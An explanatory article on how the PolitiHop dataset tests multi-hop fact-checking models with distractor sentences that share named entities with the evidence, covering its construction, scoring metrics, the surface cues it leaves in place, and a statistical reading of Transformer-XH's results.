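# Testing multi-hop reasoning models with distractors that share names with the evidence

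## How models check a claim against a chain of evidence

Automated fact checking uses software to judge whether a claim is true by comparing it with written sources. A model usually has to pick out the sentences that bear on the claim and give a verdict. Researchers call the task multi-hop when no single sentence settles the claim and the model has to combine several. A correct verdict doesn't show that the model combined them, because it may have reached the same answer by an easier route. Researchers have therefore built tests meant to block easier routes, including one that surrounds the evidence with irrelevant sentences about the same people and places.

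### A claim and its evidence

A YouTube video posted in February 2020 claimed in its title that 20 million Chinese people had converted to Islam after proof that the coronavirus did not affect Muslims. PolitiFact (2020), an American fact-checking site, traced the footage to a Facebook post of 26 May 2019 and to a YouTube post of November 2019, whose title placed the conversions in the Philippines. Its article gives 31 December 2019 as the date of the first report of the outbreak in Wuhan. A reader who combines these dates can see that the video does not show people converting because of the virus, because the footage is at least seven months older than that first report.

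The article also argues that Muslims are not immune to the disease, and notes that Iran had by then become the second centre of its spread. The reader has to supply the fact that most Iranians are Muslims. The dates rule out the video as proof, and the outbreak in Iran contradicts the premise about immunity. Neither argument involves counting converts. PolitiFact rated the post "Pants on Fire", its lowest grade.

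In *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims*, Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues (2021) use this article as an example from PolitiHop, their dataset of political claims. The claim is the statement to check. Annotators marked the sentences in the article needed to reach a verdict, which are called evidence sentences. An evidence set is a group of evidence sentences that together suffice for the verdict. A claim may have several evidence sets, as the two lines of argument about the video suggest. A non-evidence sentence is any sentence in the model's input that belongs to no annotated evidence set.

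A hop is one step of reasoning that links one piece of evidence to the next, such as the step from the date of the footage to the date of the outbreak. *HOVER* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of claims to be checked against Wikipedia, instead counts one hop for each document that a claim depends on. One claim concerns the car that "the Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season" drives. A model has to find the rookie's name, Patrick Carpentier, in an article on that season before it can identify the article on Carpentier as relevant.

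As that example suggests, hops often depend on names. A named entity, or name for short, is a person, place, organisation, date or other item that a text refers to by name, such as Wuhan, Iran or 31 December 2019. Names can also mislead a model when they appear in a distractor, which is text in the input that does not bear on the right answer but may draw the model away from it. For the claim about converts, a sentence about tariffs on goods from China would be a distractor. Ostrowski and colleagues built a test set from sentences like this, which share a name with the evidence.

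A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer using partial evidence or surface cues instead of the intended reasoning. A surface cue is a feature of the text that often accompanies the right answer but doesn't make it right, such as a stock sentence that fact checkers repeat in articles about false claims. Shortcuts can raise a model's accuracy above chance. When Jiang and colleagues gave a model their claims without evidence, it labelled 63.7% of them correctly, whereas guessing between the two labels would get about half right. With all the evidence, the model reached 81.2%.

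### PolitiHop and FEVER

PolitiHop has 500 claims, each paired with a professional fact checker's article about it. Annotators labeled each claim false, half-true or true. Ostrowski and colleagues dropped a fourth label, for claims with too little evidence, because annotators seldom used it and disagreed about when it applied.

| | Training articles | Test articles |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 300 | 200 |
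| Annotators per claim | 1 | 2 |
| Sentences per article (average) | 28 | 28 |
| Evidence sentences per article (average) | 6.33 | 11.75 |
| Evidence sets per article (average) | 2.44 | 4.08 |
| Sentences per evidence set (average) | 2.59 | 2.88 |
| Claims labelled false | 216 | 149 |
| Claims labelled half-true | 47 | 30 |
| Claims labelled true | 37 | 21 |

The test articles have more evidence because they combine two people's annotations. On average, about four in ten sentences in a test article count as evidence, compared with fewer than one in four in a training article. Ostrowski and colleagues made each evidence set from the training articles a separate example. This gave them 733 examples, and they kept 141 as a development set, which researchers use to compare versions of a model before the final test.

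The two annotators often disagreed about which sentences were evidence. Their agreement was 0.437 for evidence sentences and 0.638 for verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The instructions may be part of the reason. Annotators had to choose sentences that sum up the whole article and also provide as much evidence as possible, and two careful readers can do that with different sentences. The label "non-evidence" is therefore less certain than it sounds, because a third annotator might have chosen a sentence that the first two passed over.

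PolitiHop differs from the task of a fact checker who starts from raw sources, because a PolitiFact article already contains a worked-out argument. The dataset files that Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues (2020) released omit the summary at the end of each article, which would reveal PolitiFact's rating to the model, but keep the reasoning that leads to the rating.

The FEVER dataset (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is older and much larger than PolitiHop, with 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims by taking facts from Wikipedia and negating them, swapping one name for another, or making them more general or more specific. Other annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and recorded the sentences that justified the first two labels. Models have to find the evidence in Wikipedia themselves, whereas PolitiHop provides the relevant article.

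Some FEVER claims need several sentences of evidence. One example is the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. A sentence from one Wikipedia page places the riots in Los Angeles County, and a sentence from another page gives that county as the most populous. The shared name connects the two sentences, so it is reasonable for a model to look for shared names. But 83.2% of FEVER claims need only one sentence, compared with the 24.8% that Ostrowski and colleagues report for PolitiHop. A model can therefore do well on FEVER while rarely combining sentences, which makes FEVER a weak test of multi-hop reasoning.

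### How the two models reach a verdict

Ostrowski and colleagues compared two models. BERT is a language model that Google researchers published in 2019. It accepts at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, too few for an average PolitiFact article of about 570 words, and here it reads the article one sentence at a time:

1. The model joins the claim, the name of its speaker and one sentence of the article into a single input, with a special marker at the front.
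2. BERT turns each token of this input into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the tokens around it. The vector at the marker serves as a summary of the whole input.
3. One small layer turns the summary vector into a probability for each verdict. Another turns it into a weight for the importance of the sentence.
4. Once it has done this for every sentence, the model multiplies each sentence's verdict probabilities by that sentence's weight and adds up the products.

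In symbols, for a verdict *y* and an article with sentences *s*:

P(*y* | article) = Σₛ P(*y* | *s*) × w(*s*)

If an article has three sentences with importance weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model puts the probability of "false" at 0.9 on the first, 0.5 on the second and 0.2 on the third, the article's overall probability of "false" is 0.54 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.71. The model also selects the sentences with the highest weights as evidence. In training, it learns to give the verdict and choose the evidence together, from its errors on both.

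This calculation treats each sentence separately. The sentence that dates the footage and the sentence that dates the outbreak each add to the sum, but no step compares the two dates. BERT may still get the verdict right, because fact checkers often write the comparison down. One sentence in the article on the video states that both posts appeared before the first report of the outbreak, and a model could rely on that sentence alone.

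The other model is Transformer-XH, by Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer-XH*, who designed it for tasks in which the evidence lies scattered over several texts. It starts from the same summary vectors but passes them through extra layers before it scores them. In each extra layer, every sentence draws information from the others through attention, a calculation that decides how much each of them should contribute. For sentence *i*, the layer computes

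a(*i*, *j*) = softmaxⱼ( q(*i*) · k(*j*) / √d )

new information for *i* = Σⱼ a(*i*, *j*) × v(*j*)

The layer derives three vectors from each sentence: a query q, which represents the information to draw from other sentences, a key k, which is compared with other sentences' queries, and a value v, the content it passes on. Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns the matching scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then combines the new information with the existing vector for sentence *i*. After the last extra layer, the model computes verdict probabilities, importance weights and their weighted sum exactly as BERT does.

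Each extra layer corresponds to one hop. After the first layer, the vector for the sentence about the outbreak can also carry the date of the footage. A second layer can pass this combined information to a third sentence. Ostrowski and colleagues used three layers, as Zhao and colleagues had, and also tried every number from one to seven. They linked every sentence to every other, so information can travel between any two sentences in a single layer, and further layers let the model combine it in more steps. This design makes multi-step reasoning possible, but it does not show whether the trained model reasons this way or relies on some cue that happens to work.

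BERT as used here is Transformer-XH without the extra layers, so comparing the two models shows what those layers contribute. Zhao and colleagues had reported that Transformer-XH did especially well on FEVER claims that need more than one piece of evidence, which gave reason to expect an advantage on PolitiHop.

Both models date from 2019 and 2020, and few people would build a fact checker this way now. Current language models read the claim and the whole article as one input and write a verdict, with supporting sentences if the user asks for them. They don't need separate hop layers because every layer can pass information between distant parts of the text. Language models now also do some of the annotation. *PrimeFacts*, a corpus of 13,106 PolitiFact articles from 2007 to 2025, uses them to find the evidence in each article and rewrite it so that each piece makes sense on its own. The older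 models are still useful to study because they expose a weight for every sentence, which makes it easy to check which sentences they selected.

### How researchers score the models

Label accuracy is the share of claims for which the model gives the right verdict. On PolitiHop, it can overstate how well a model checks claims. A program that always answers "false" scores 74.5%, because 149 of the 200 test claims are false.

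Macro-F1 corrects for this by weighting the three verdicts equally. Precision for a verdict is the share of predictions of that verdict that are correct. Recall is the share of claims belonging to that verdict that the model labels correctly. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the three verdicts. The program that always answers "false" gets an F1 of 85.4 on false claims and zero on the other two verdicts, for a macro-F1 of 28.5. Ostrowski and colleagues report almost the same result for this baseline, with 75.0% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 28.6. Macro-F1 is noisier than accuracy because the test set has only 21 true claims, so one more or one fewer correct answer among them changes recall for that verdict by almost five points.

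Ostrowski and colleagues score evidence selection by computing precision and F1 on the six sentences to which the model gives the most weight. They use six because a single annotator marks about that many per article. The FEVER score counts a claim as correct only if the verdict is right and the selected sentences include at least one full evidence set.

Suppose an article has ten sentences and two evidence sets, one made up of sentences 3 and 7 and the other of sentences 2, 4 and 9. Two models give the right verdict but select different sentences.

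| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences selected | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 |
| Evidence sentences among them | 3, 4, 7 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Precision | 3 of 6 = 50% | 3 of 6 = 50% |
| Recall | 3 of 5 = 60% | 3 of 5 = 60% |
| Evidence F1 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| Full evidence set found | yes (3 and 7) | no |
| Counts towards the FEVER score | yes | no |

Model B has only part of each of the two arguments. Requiring a full set of evidence can lower a system's score considerably. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built for FEVER labeled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to provide the right evidence.

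Evidence scores on PolitiHop's development and test sets are hard to compare because models always select six sentences. A development example has a single evidence set, and if that set has two sentences, precision cannot exceed 33%. The test set pools the sentences marked by two annotators, so far more sentences count as evidence, but six selections can cover only about half of the evidence in an average article. The FEVER score does not penalize surplus sentences, so a model finds a full set more easily when the input is short and six sentences make up much of it.

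None of these scores depends on the order of the sentences, although the word "chain" suggests one. The FEVER score also does not require the verdict to be based on the selected evidence. A model that ranks a full evidence set among its top six sentences but bases its verdict on the wording of the claim gets the same credit as one that reasons from the evidence.

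## How the test set is built and what cue it probes

Evidence scores record which sentences a model selected, but not why. The model may have relied on names. The evidence on the supposed converts mentions Wuhan, China and Iran, and a model could learn to favour sentences with names like these without working out how those sentences relate to the claim. Ostrowski and colleagues built their test set so that favouring such names wouldn't help.

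### The procedure

The models read each article in one of three versions. The full-article version contains every sentence. The even split contains all the evidence sentences and at most as many non-evidence sentences from the same article. The entity-overlap set replaces every non-evidence sentence in the even split with an entity-overlap distractor, which shares at least one named entity with the evidence sentences. The paper calls this version "adversarial", although the replacements are random rather than picked to defeat a particular model.

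The procedure for one claim is:

1. Keep every evidence sentence in the article.
2. Draw non-evidence sentences at random from the same article until they equal the evidence sentences in number, or until the article runs out. The result is the even split.
3. List the names that occur in the evidence sentences.
4. For each non-evidence sentence, draw a random sentence from any PolitiFact article that contains at least one name on the list, and put it in place of the non-evidence sentence.
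5. Leave the claim, its speaker, the evidence sentences and the verdict as they were.

Atanasova's doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), contains a revised version of the paper and specifies that the draw in step 2 is random.

The split between evidence and non-evidence sentences is close to even only in the test set. In the development set, each evidence set becomes a separate example that includes all the non-evidence sentences step 2 drew for the claim. A claim with a one-sentence evidence set and a three-sentence evidence set therefore gives two examples, each with four non-evidence sentences. A randomly picked sentence is evidence one time in five in the shorter example and three times in seven in the longer one, compared with about one time in two in the test set.

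The paper leaves out some details that affect which distractors are selected. It doesn't name the program that found the names, and such programs differ in whether they count dates, numbers or nationalities as names. It also doesn't explain what counts as a match. A program that compares spellings would match the country of Georgia with the American state, but would not match "China" with "Chinese".

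How the program draws distractors also affects which names appear in them. Suppose 300 PolitiFact sentences mention Facebook, 200 mention China and 5 mention Wuhan, and no sentence mentions more than one of these names. If every sentence is equally likely to be drawn, only about one distractor in a hundred will mention Wuhan. If the program first picks one of the three names with equal probability and then a sentence containing it, one in three will.

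### One claim before and after the swap

The article on the supposed converts has twelve sentences, not counting the final line that gives the rating. Suppose the annotators marked five of them as evidence, in two sets. One set contains the three sentences that date the Facebook post, the YouTube post and the outbreak in Wuhan, and the other contains the two about Muslims' immunity and the spread to Iran.

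The five sentences contain seven names, not counting dates, religions and the name of the disease: Facebook, YouTube, the Philippines, Wuhan, China, Iran and the New York Times, which PolitiFact cites for the spread in Iran. Seven non-evidence sentences remain in the article, and the even split keeps five of them. The table shows one possible draw, in which all the distractors are invented.

| Non-evidence sentence in the even split | Name shared with the evidence | Invented distractor that replaces it | Name shared with the evidence |
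|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line about a YouTube video that recommends conversion | YouTube | "The campaign posted the advertisement on YouTube a week before the vote in Ohio." | YouTube |
| Description of men reciting a statement of faith | none | "The White House raised tariffs on steel from China." | China |
| Notice about Facebook's efforts to combat false news | Facebook | "Facebook told Congress that it had removed the accounts." | Facebook |
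| Quotation about why a pandemic could spread in the Middle East | none | "General Motors sells more cars in China than in the United States." | China |
| Newsweek's report on the danger to inmates of prison camps in China | China | "A post on Facebook misquotes Abraham Lincoln." | Facebook |

The swap raises the number of non-evidence sentences that share a name with the evidence from three to all five. The correct verdict is still "false", and the same five evidence sentences still support it.

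Ostrowski and colleagues argue that the set tests whether a model can recognise non-evidence sentences even when they contain relevant names. Atanasova explains more fully that a shared name is a surface feature and does not make a sentence relevant to the claim. For example, the invented sentence about steel mentions China but has no bearing on when someone filmed the video.

As the FEVER claim about the Rodney King riots showed, a shared name can also be a real link between two pieces of evidence. In *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) advise people who build multi-hop questions to ensure that each text in a chain shares information with another text in the chain or is linked to it by entailment. The swap penalises a model only if the model treats the shared name as sufficient evidence of a link.

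### How far names alone would take a model

A hypothetical program has a list of the seven names and must select six of the ten sentences. It chooses at random from the sentences that contain a listed name. Before the swap, eight sentences qualify, five of which are evidence, so the program selects 6 × 5/8 = 3.75 evidence sentences on average. After the swap, all ten qualify and the average falls to 3, the same as without the list.

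A slightly better program counts the listed names in each sentence. The sentence about Iran has three, while the sentences about Wuhan and the YouTube post of November 2019 have two each. The program always selects these three sentences and fills the remaining three places at random from the sentences with one listed name. Five sentences have one listed name before the swap and seven do after it, and in both cases two are evidence.

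| How the program selects six sentences | Precision before the swap | Precision after | Chance of a full evidence set before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| Any listed name | 63% | 50% | 79% | 48% |
| Number of listed names | 70% | 64% | 90% | 71% |

In this example, the swap removes the whole advantage of looking for a listed name, but less than half of the advantage of counting listed names to find a full set. A distractor needs only one shared name, whereas an evidence sentence often contains several. To defeat counting, a test would also have to match the number of shared names.

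Both programs are also given the names that occur in the evidence, whereas a real model would have to infer them from names that recur in the input or appear in the claim. A random baseline that selects six of the ten sentences finds a full evidence set almost half the time.

### Measuring the overlap

Ostrowski and colleagues measure overlap as the number of names that occur in both groups of sentences, divided by the number that occur in either. If *E* is the set of names in the evidence sentences and *N* is the set of names in the non-evidence sentences, then

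overlap = |*E* ∩ *N*| / |*E* ∪ *N*|

The result is 0 if the groups have no name in common and 1 if they contain exactly the same names. A name counts once, however many sentences mention it.

In the example, *E* has seven names. Before the swap, *N* has five: YouTube, Facebook, the Middle East, Newsweek and China. Three of these are also in *E*, so the two groups contain 7 + 5 − 3 = 9 different names and the overlap is 3/9, or 33%. After the swap, *N* has nine names, because the distractors bring in Ohio, the White House, Congress, General Motors, the United States and Abraham Lincoln. The two groups still share the same three names, but they now contain 7 + 9 − 3 = 13 different names, so the overlap falls to 3/13, or 23%.

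The overlap has therefore fallen, even though the rule in step 4 guarantees that every non-evidence sentence now shares a name with the evidence. Sentences from one article tend to mention the same few people and places, while those from five different articles mention different ones.

It is unknown whether overlap rose in the actual data. The paper gives no figure for the even split, and the notes published with the data and code don't mention the entity-overlap set. Ostrowski and colleagues do measure overlap within the development part of that set, comparing examples below 40% with those at or above it. The percentages they report fit groups of 61 and 69 examples, so roughly half the examples are on each side of the 40% threshold.

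Those two groups add up to 130, but the development set has 141 examples. The missing 11 may be examples whose evidence contains no names, which would leave step 4 with nothing to match. The paper doesn't say how the program handled such examples.

### What the swap changes besides names

Each replacement is a different sentence from a different article, so it differs from the original in several ways besides the names. Any change in score may therefore not be due to names alone.

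The largest difference is probably the topic. In the even split, all ten sentences share a topic, such as a video, a virus or a religion. After the swap, the five evidence sentences still share a topic, but the five distractors are about tariffs, cars and elections. A model that looks for sentences on the same subject as the claim can discard these distractors more easily than the sentences they replaced. This could make the entity-overlap set easier than the even split, and Transformer-XH did select evidence more precisely on it. Separating the effect of topic from the effect of shared names would require another set, with distractors from other articles that share no name with the evidence.

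The swap can also remove unannotated support for the verdict. For example, Newsweek's report on the danger to inmates in China's "Muslim prison camps" is another reason to doubt that Muslims are immune. If the annotators didn't mark it, it counts as non-evidence and the swap removes it. This makes the verdict a little harder to reach, but it makes the evidence easier to select because a sentence that closely resembles evidence is gone. Such sentences are probably common in PolitiHop, because its annotators often disagreed about what to mark.

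Some sentences also depend on their neighbours. The sentence about the Facebook post of May 2019 opens with "That's because", which refers back to the notice that Facebook had flagged the post. When a sentence about Congress replaces the notice, the opening no longer makes sense. A human reader would notice the break at once, but BERT can't detect it, and Transformer-XH doesn't receive the order of the sentences in the standard set-up. Ostrowski and colleagues supplied sentence positions only in a separate experiment. Such breaks matter more for current language models, which process the whole input in order and could use a break to identify a distractor.

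Style changes less, because every replacement comes from PolitiFact, but it still varies with the topic. A fact check of a budget figure may contain percentages and official reports, while one of a viral video may contain captions and dates of posts. A model can learn, without looking at any names, that a sentence about unemployment rates rarely helps with a claim about a video.

### Common names and accidental evidence

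A shared name can be a weak link between articles. PolitiFact often checks posts on Facebook, so the name "Facebook" appears in articles on very different subjects. Two articles that mention it may have nothing in common except where the claims circulated. A distractor that shares only this name with the evidence is unlikely to mislead a model trained on many PolitiFact articles, because the name appears in both evidence and non-evidence sentences in the training data.

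The name "Facebook" also occurs in a stock notice. The article on the supposed converts includes a notice that Facebook had flagged the post as part of its efforts against false news, and PolitiFact prints the same notice in other articles about Facebook posts. When the evidence mentions Facebook, step 4 can replace this notice with an identical copy from another article, which changes nothing. Step 4 can also insert the notice into an example that didn't have it. Because the notice accompanies claims that someone has reported as suspect, it may push the model towards "false" for reasons unrelated to overlap.

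Rare names cause the opposite problem. Most PolitiFact sentences that mention Wuhan are probably about the coronavirus, so a distractor that shares this name may well be relevant. For example, step 4 might draw a sentence like "Doctors in Wuhan saw the first patients in December 2019" (invented here) from another article. Together with the date of the footage, this sentence would help show that the video is older than the outbreak. The scoring would still count it as an error if the model selected it, even though it happens to be evidence.

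The procedure as described has no step to catch such cases. It doesn't exclude articles about related claims, and "any PolitiFact article" could even include the one that the swap started from. If the draw favours common names, accidental evidence is probably uncommon, but then more of the distractors are as loosely connected as those about Facebook. A person could check a sample of the distractors and remove any that bear on the claim, but the paper reports no such check.

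### Which matches each model can see

The distractors share names with the evidence but need not share any with the claim. This matters for BERT because its only inputs are the sentence, the claim and the name of the claim's speaker. When BERT processes the distractor "Facebook told Congress that it had removed the accounts", its input doesn't include the evidence sentence that also mentions Facebook, so it can't treat one as a continuation of the other.

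BERT can detect when a sentence resembles the claim, and the swap may leave fewer irrelevant sentences that do, rather than more. In the table's example, the claim mentions the Chinese, Islam, Muslims and the coronavirus. Of the five original non-evidence sentences, all but the notice about Facebook mention at least one of these or a close variant, such as "Muslim" or "China". Of the five invented distractors, only the two about China do.

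Overlap with the evidence could still affect BERT indirectly. If a name occurs in both the evidence and the claim, a distractor that shares it will also match the claim. BERT may also have learned in training that evidence sentences tend to contain names, regardless of which ones, and the swap puts a name in every non-evidence sentence. The PolitiHop paper does not clearly distinguish these routes in its conclusion. It states that overlap between the claim and the evidence sentences misleads BERT, but the experiment's measure compares evidence with non-evidence sentences and leaves out the claim.

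Transformer-XH can in principle detect every match, but its extra layers work on the summary vectors instead of comparing the words directly. These layers have a hidden size of 64, compared with 768 in BERT. Depending on what the model learned to keep, a summary may still identify Wuhan or may only record that the sentence mentions some Chinese city. If the summary has lost the name, the model will withstand a distractor that mentions Wuhan, but only because it could not detect the match.

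The distractors Atanasova describes in another part of the thesis would have tested both models more directly. Those sentences were selected for high overlap with the claim, which BERT could detect, but they don't contain enough information to settle it. The PolitiHop distractors also don't have to fit together or support another verdict, unlike the paragraphs added in AddDoc, a method for testing question-answering models.

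### Cues that the swap leaves in place

Names are one of several surface cues that researchers have found in multi-hop tasks. Mavi and colleagues cite experiments that trace much of the accuracy on multi-hop questions to pattern matching and single-step reasoning. Two early examples, from 2019, concern HotpotQA, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia meant to require facts from more than one article.

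According to Atanasova's summary, Chen and Durrett (2019) found that models without multi-hop reasoning still performed well on a large part of the test data. Their models scored each sentence separately, much as BERT does on PolitiHop. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min and colleagues (2019) used a version of BERT that processes one paragraph at a time and reached an F1 of 67 on HotpotQA, close to the best multi-hop models of the time. They concluded that even a question with several parts may need only one step if it asks for a specific type of thing, or if the text contains redundant facts.

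One question in the survey by Mavi and colleagues asks for the national bird of the nation that has a negative carbon footprint. The answer is the raven. The model is meant to identify the country and then look up its bird, but it can skip the first step in two ways. It can find a sentence that contains the words "national bird", which is question-word matching, or it can look for any bird in the text, which is a cue from the answer type. If the text mentions only one bird, both shortcuts lead to the right answer, and adding sentences that share the name of the country would not block either of them, whereas adding a second national bird would.

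In fact checking, the equivalent of matching question words is looking for sentences that repeat the claim's wording. The entity-overlap set doesn't block this and may make it more effective, because random sentences from other articles will usually repeat less of the claim than sentences from the claim's own article. Answer type matters little on PolitiHop because the only possible answers are "false", "half-true" and "true".

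Label frequency matters much more. The swap changes no verdicts, so a model that always answers "false" will get the same accuracy on both sets. The speaker's name can also lead a model to answer "false". PolitiHop lists the speaker of the claim about converts as "Viral image", and a model may learn that claims from such a source are usually false. The swap doesn't change the speaker, so a verdict based on the speaker will stay the same whichever distractors are chosen.

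Models can also answer from memory. Mavi and colleagues give the example of asking who was US president in the year the Second World War began. The intended reasoning combines the date of the war with the dates of Roosevelt's presidency, but a model that learned the answer in training doesn't need the texts that give these dates. Similarly, a language model trained after PolitiFact published its February 2020 fact check may have learned the verdict from the article, and could then repeat it whatever sentences the input contained. BERT came out before the fact check, so it can't have learned the verdict in its original training.

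## What the PolitiHop experiment found

Ostrowski and colleagues trained Transformer-XH on the even split, then tested it on both that split and the entity-overlap set. The model got fewer verdicts right on the entity-overlap set but selected evidence more precisely. They concluded that the model is robust to shared names.

The researchers trained the model first on LIAR-PLUS, a larger collection of PolitiFact claims with summaries extracted automatically from the articles, and then on PolitiHop. They made four passes through each dataset and kept the version with the highest macro-F1 on the development set. Adding LIAR-PLUS raised Transformer-XH's verdict accuracy on full articles from 75.5%, about the same as always answering "false", to 80.5%. The paper gives a single score for each result and no measure of spread, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary if the same model were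 trained again.

### Scores on the two sets

| | Test: even split | Test: entity-overlap set | Change | Development: even split | Development: entity-overlap set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 82.0 | 77.0 | −5.0 | 71.6 | 70.9 | −0.7 |
| Macro-F1 | 62.9 | 56.4 | −6.5 | 58.1 | 56.5 | −1.6 |
| Evidence F1 | 58.2 | 63.6 | +5.4 | 47.7 | 49.9 | +2.2 |
| Evidence precision | 66.7 | 76.0 | +9.3 | 35.5 | 38.7 | +3.2 |
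| FEVER score | 31.0 | 33.5 | +2.5 | 52.5 | 46.8 | −5.7 |

Transformer-XH gets 164 of the 200 test claims right on the even split and 154 on the entity-overlap set. A program that always answers "false" gets 149 right, so the model's lead shrinks from 15 claims to 5. Its macro-F1 is still about twice the program's 28.5, so it recognises some half-true and true claims.

Of the six sentences the model selected for each test claim, on average about 4.0 were evidence before the swap and 4.6 after it. A random selection would contain about three evidence sentences. The FEVER score rose much less, from 62 claims to 67, because it also requires the right verdict. The model found a full evidence set for 38% of the claims it judged correctly before the swap and 44% after it.

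On the development set, the FEVER score instead fell from 74 of the 141 examples to 66, although the model got only one fewer verdict right and its evidence precision rose. Either the model found fewer full evidence sets, or it found them more often in examples where its verdict was wrong. The published scores don't distinguish these cases.

Ostrowski and colleagues describe Transformer-XH's performance on the two sets as similar, and note that its FEVER score is higher on the entity-overlap set in the test data but lower in the development data. They don't report BERT's scores for this comparison. On full articles, BERT was almost as good as Transformer-XH, with 79.5% accuracy and 52.2% evidence precision, compared with 80.5% and 54.5%. BERT might therefore have performed just as well after the swap, in which case the extra layers would not explain the result.

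### Why evidence selection improved while verdicts got worse

Evidence selection probably improved because the distractors are on a different topic, which makes them easier to reject than the sentences they replaced. An earlier version of the paper gives some support for this explanation. In it, Ostrowski and colleagues tested Transformer-XH on the entity-overlap set after three kinds of training.

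| Version of the articles used in training | Accuracy | Evidence precision | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full articles | 77.0 | 75.6 | 33.0 |
| Even split | 77.0 | 76.0 | 33.5 |
| Entity-overlap set | 79.0 | 83.4 | 38.5 |

Training on entity-overlap distractors made the model much better at rejecting them. The distractors must therefore share some feature that a model can learn to detect, other than the name, which also appears in the evidence. Their unrelated topic is the obvious candidate, although the experiment doesn't isolate it. The trained model rejected most of the distractors, but its verdict accuracy rose by only two points, or four claims.

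Non-evidence sentences also contribute to the verdict, so accuracy may have fallen because the swap removed any that pointed towards the right answer.

Suppose an input has five evidence sentences with weights of 0.12 each and five non-evidence sentences with weights of 0.08 each. Every sentence gives "false" a probability of 0.6 and "half-true" a probability of 0.4, so the model correctly answers "false". The swap then replaces the non-evidence sentences with five distractors that give "false" 0.3 and "half-true" 0.7. If the weights stay the same, the probability of "false" falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48, and the model wrongly answers "half-true", even though it still ranks every evidence sentence above every distractor.

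The stock notice about Facebook flagging a post may also matter. Zhang, Zhang and Zhou (2024) found in *Causal Walk* that it appears 85 times in PolitiHop's training data and strongly correlates with the verdict "false". If the swap removes the notice, the model loses a shortcut rather than being misled by a distractor. The swap can also insert the notice, so overall it could help or hurt the model.

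Another possibility is that the shared names themselves mislead the model about the verdict, as the test's design assumes. Three more test sets could help separate these explanations. The table shows the accuracy each explanation predicts if it accounts for the whole fall.

| Further test set | Lost context in general | Lost stock notice | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors from other articles that share no name with the evidence | stays low | stays low | recovers |
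| Even split with the entity-overlap distractors added and nothing removed | recovers | recovers | stays low |
| Entity-overlap set with any removed notice put back | stays low | recovers | stays low |

Several causes may act together, so accuracy might recover only partly. The second set also has a longer input, which could affect the model by itself. An easier first check would be a count of errors by verdict, which the paper doesn't give. If most of the new errors are false claims that the model now labels half-true or true, it becomes more likely that the model lost a cue for "false".

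### Whether the fall in accuracy could be chance

Small changes to the model affect its accuracy about as much as the swap did. Ostrowski and colleagues trained and tested seven versions of Transformer-XH on the even split, with one to seven extra layers.

| | Lowest of the seven versions | Highest of the seven versions | Three-layer version on the entity-overlap set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.5 | 82.0 | 77.0 |
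| Macro-F1 | 55.3 | 65.0 | 56.4 |
| Evidence F1 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 63.6 |
| Evidence precision | 66.0 | 67.6 | 76.0 |
| FEVER score | 31.0 | 35.0 | 33.5 |

Accuracy, macro-F1 and the FEVER score on the entity-overlap set all lie within the range for the even split, but the two evidence scores lie well outside it. The better evidence selection is therefore probably real, while the worse verdicts may not be.

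The differences between the seven versions look mostly like noise. The five-layer version had the highest macro-F1 on the development set and the lowest on the test set, while the four-layer version had the lowest on the development set and the highest on the test set. The three-layer version, which the researchers used to compare the two sets, tied for the highest test accuracy on the even split. Some of its 82.0% may be luck that would disappear with almost any change to the input. When Zhang and colleagues retrained Transformer-XH, its accuracy was 1.5 points higher on the entity-overlap set than on the original articles.

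This range is only a rough guide because it comes from comparing differently trained models, whereas the swap compares two inputs to the same model. A direct test has to count how often the model's prediction for the same claim changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The simplest calculation leaves out the fact that both sets contain the same claims. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the standard error, which is how far a score is likely to stray by chance, as about 4 points for a model with 50% accuracy on 164 questions. By the same formula, an accuracy of 82% on 200 claims has a standard error of 2.7 points. The difference between two such scores on separate sets of claims would have a standard error of about 4 points, so a fall of 5 points would be unremarkable. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real effect,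 would be about 0.21, and researchers often take values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

But the claims are the same, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing results question by question in such cases. Across 40 pairs of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a paired test, which compares results this way, typically needs fewer than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

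The standard paired test for right and wrong answers is McNemar's test, which, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, explain, uses only the items on which two results disagree. Here, let *b* be the number of claims that the model gets right on the even split and wrong on the entity-overlap set, and *c* the number that go the other way. If the swap has no real effect, each changed claim is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with a general one, uses the exact form of the test:

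p = 2 × P(X ≤ *c*), where X follows a binomial distribution with *b* + *c* tosses and a probability of ½

This form applies when *c* is smaller than *b*. The published accuracies imply that *b* − *c* is 10 but don't determine *b* and *c* individually, and the p-value depends heavily on their values.

| Right to wrong (*b*) | Wrong to right (*c*) | Net loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.002 |
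| 15 | 5 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.20 |

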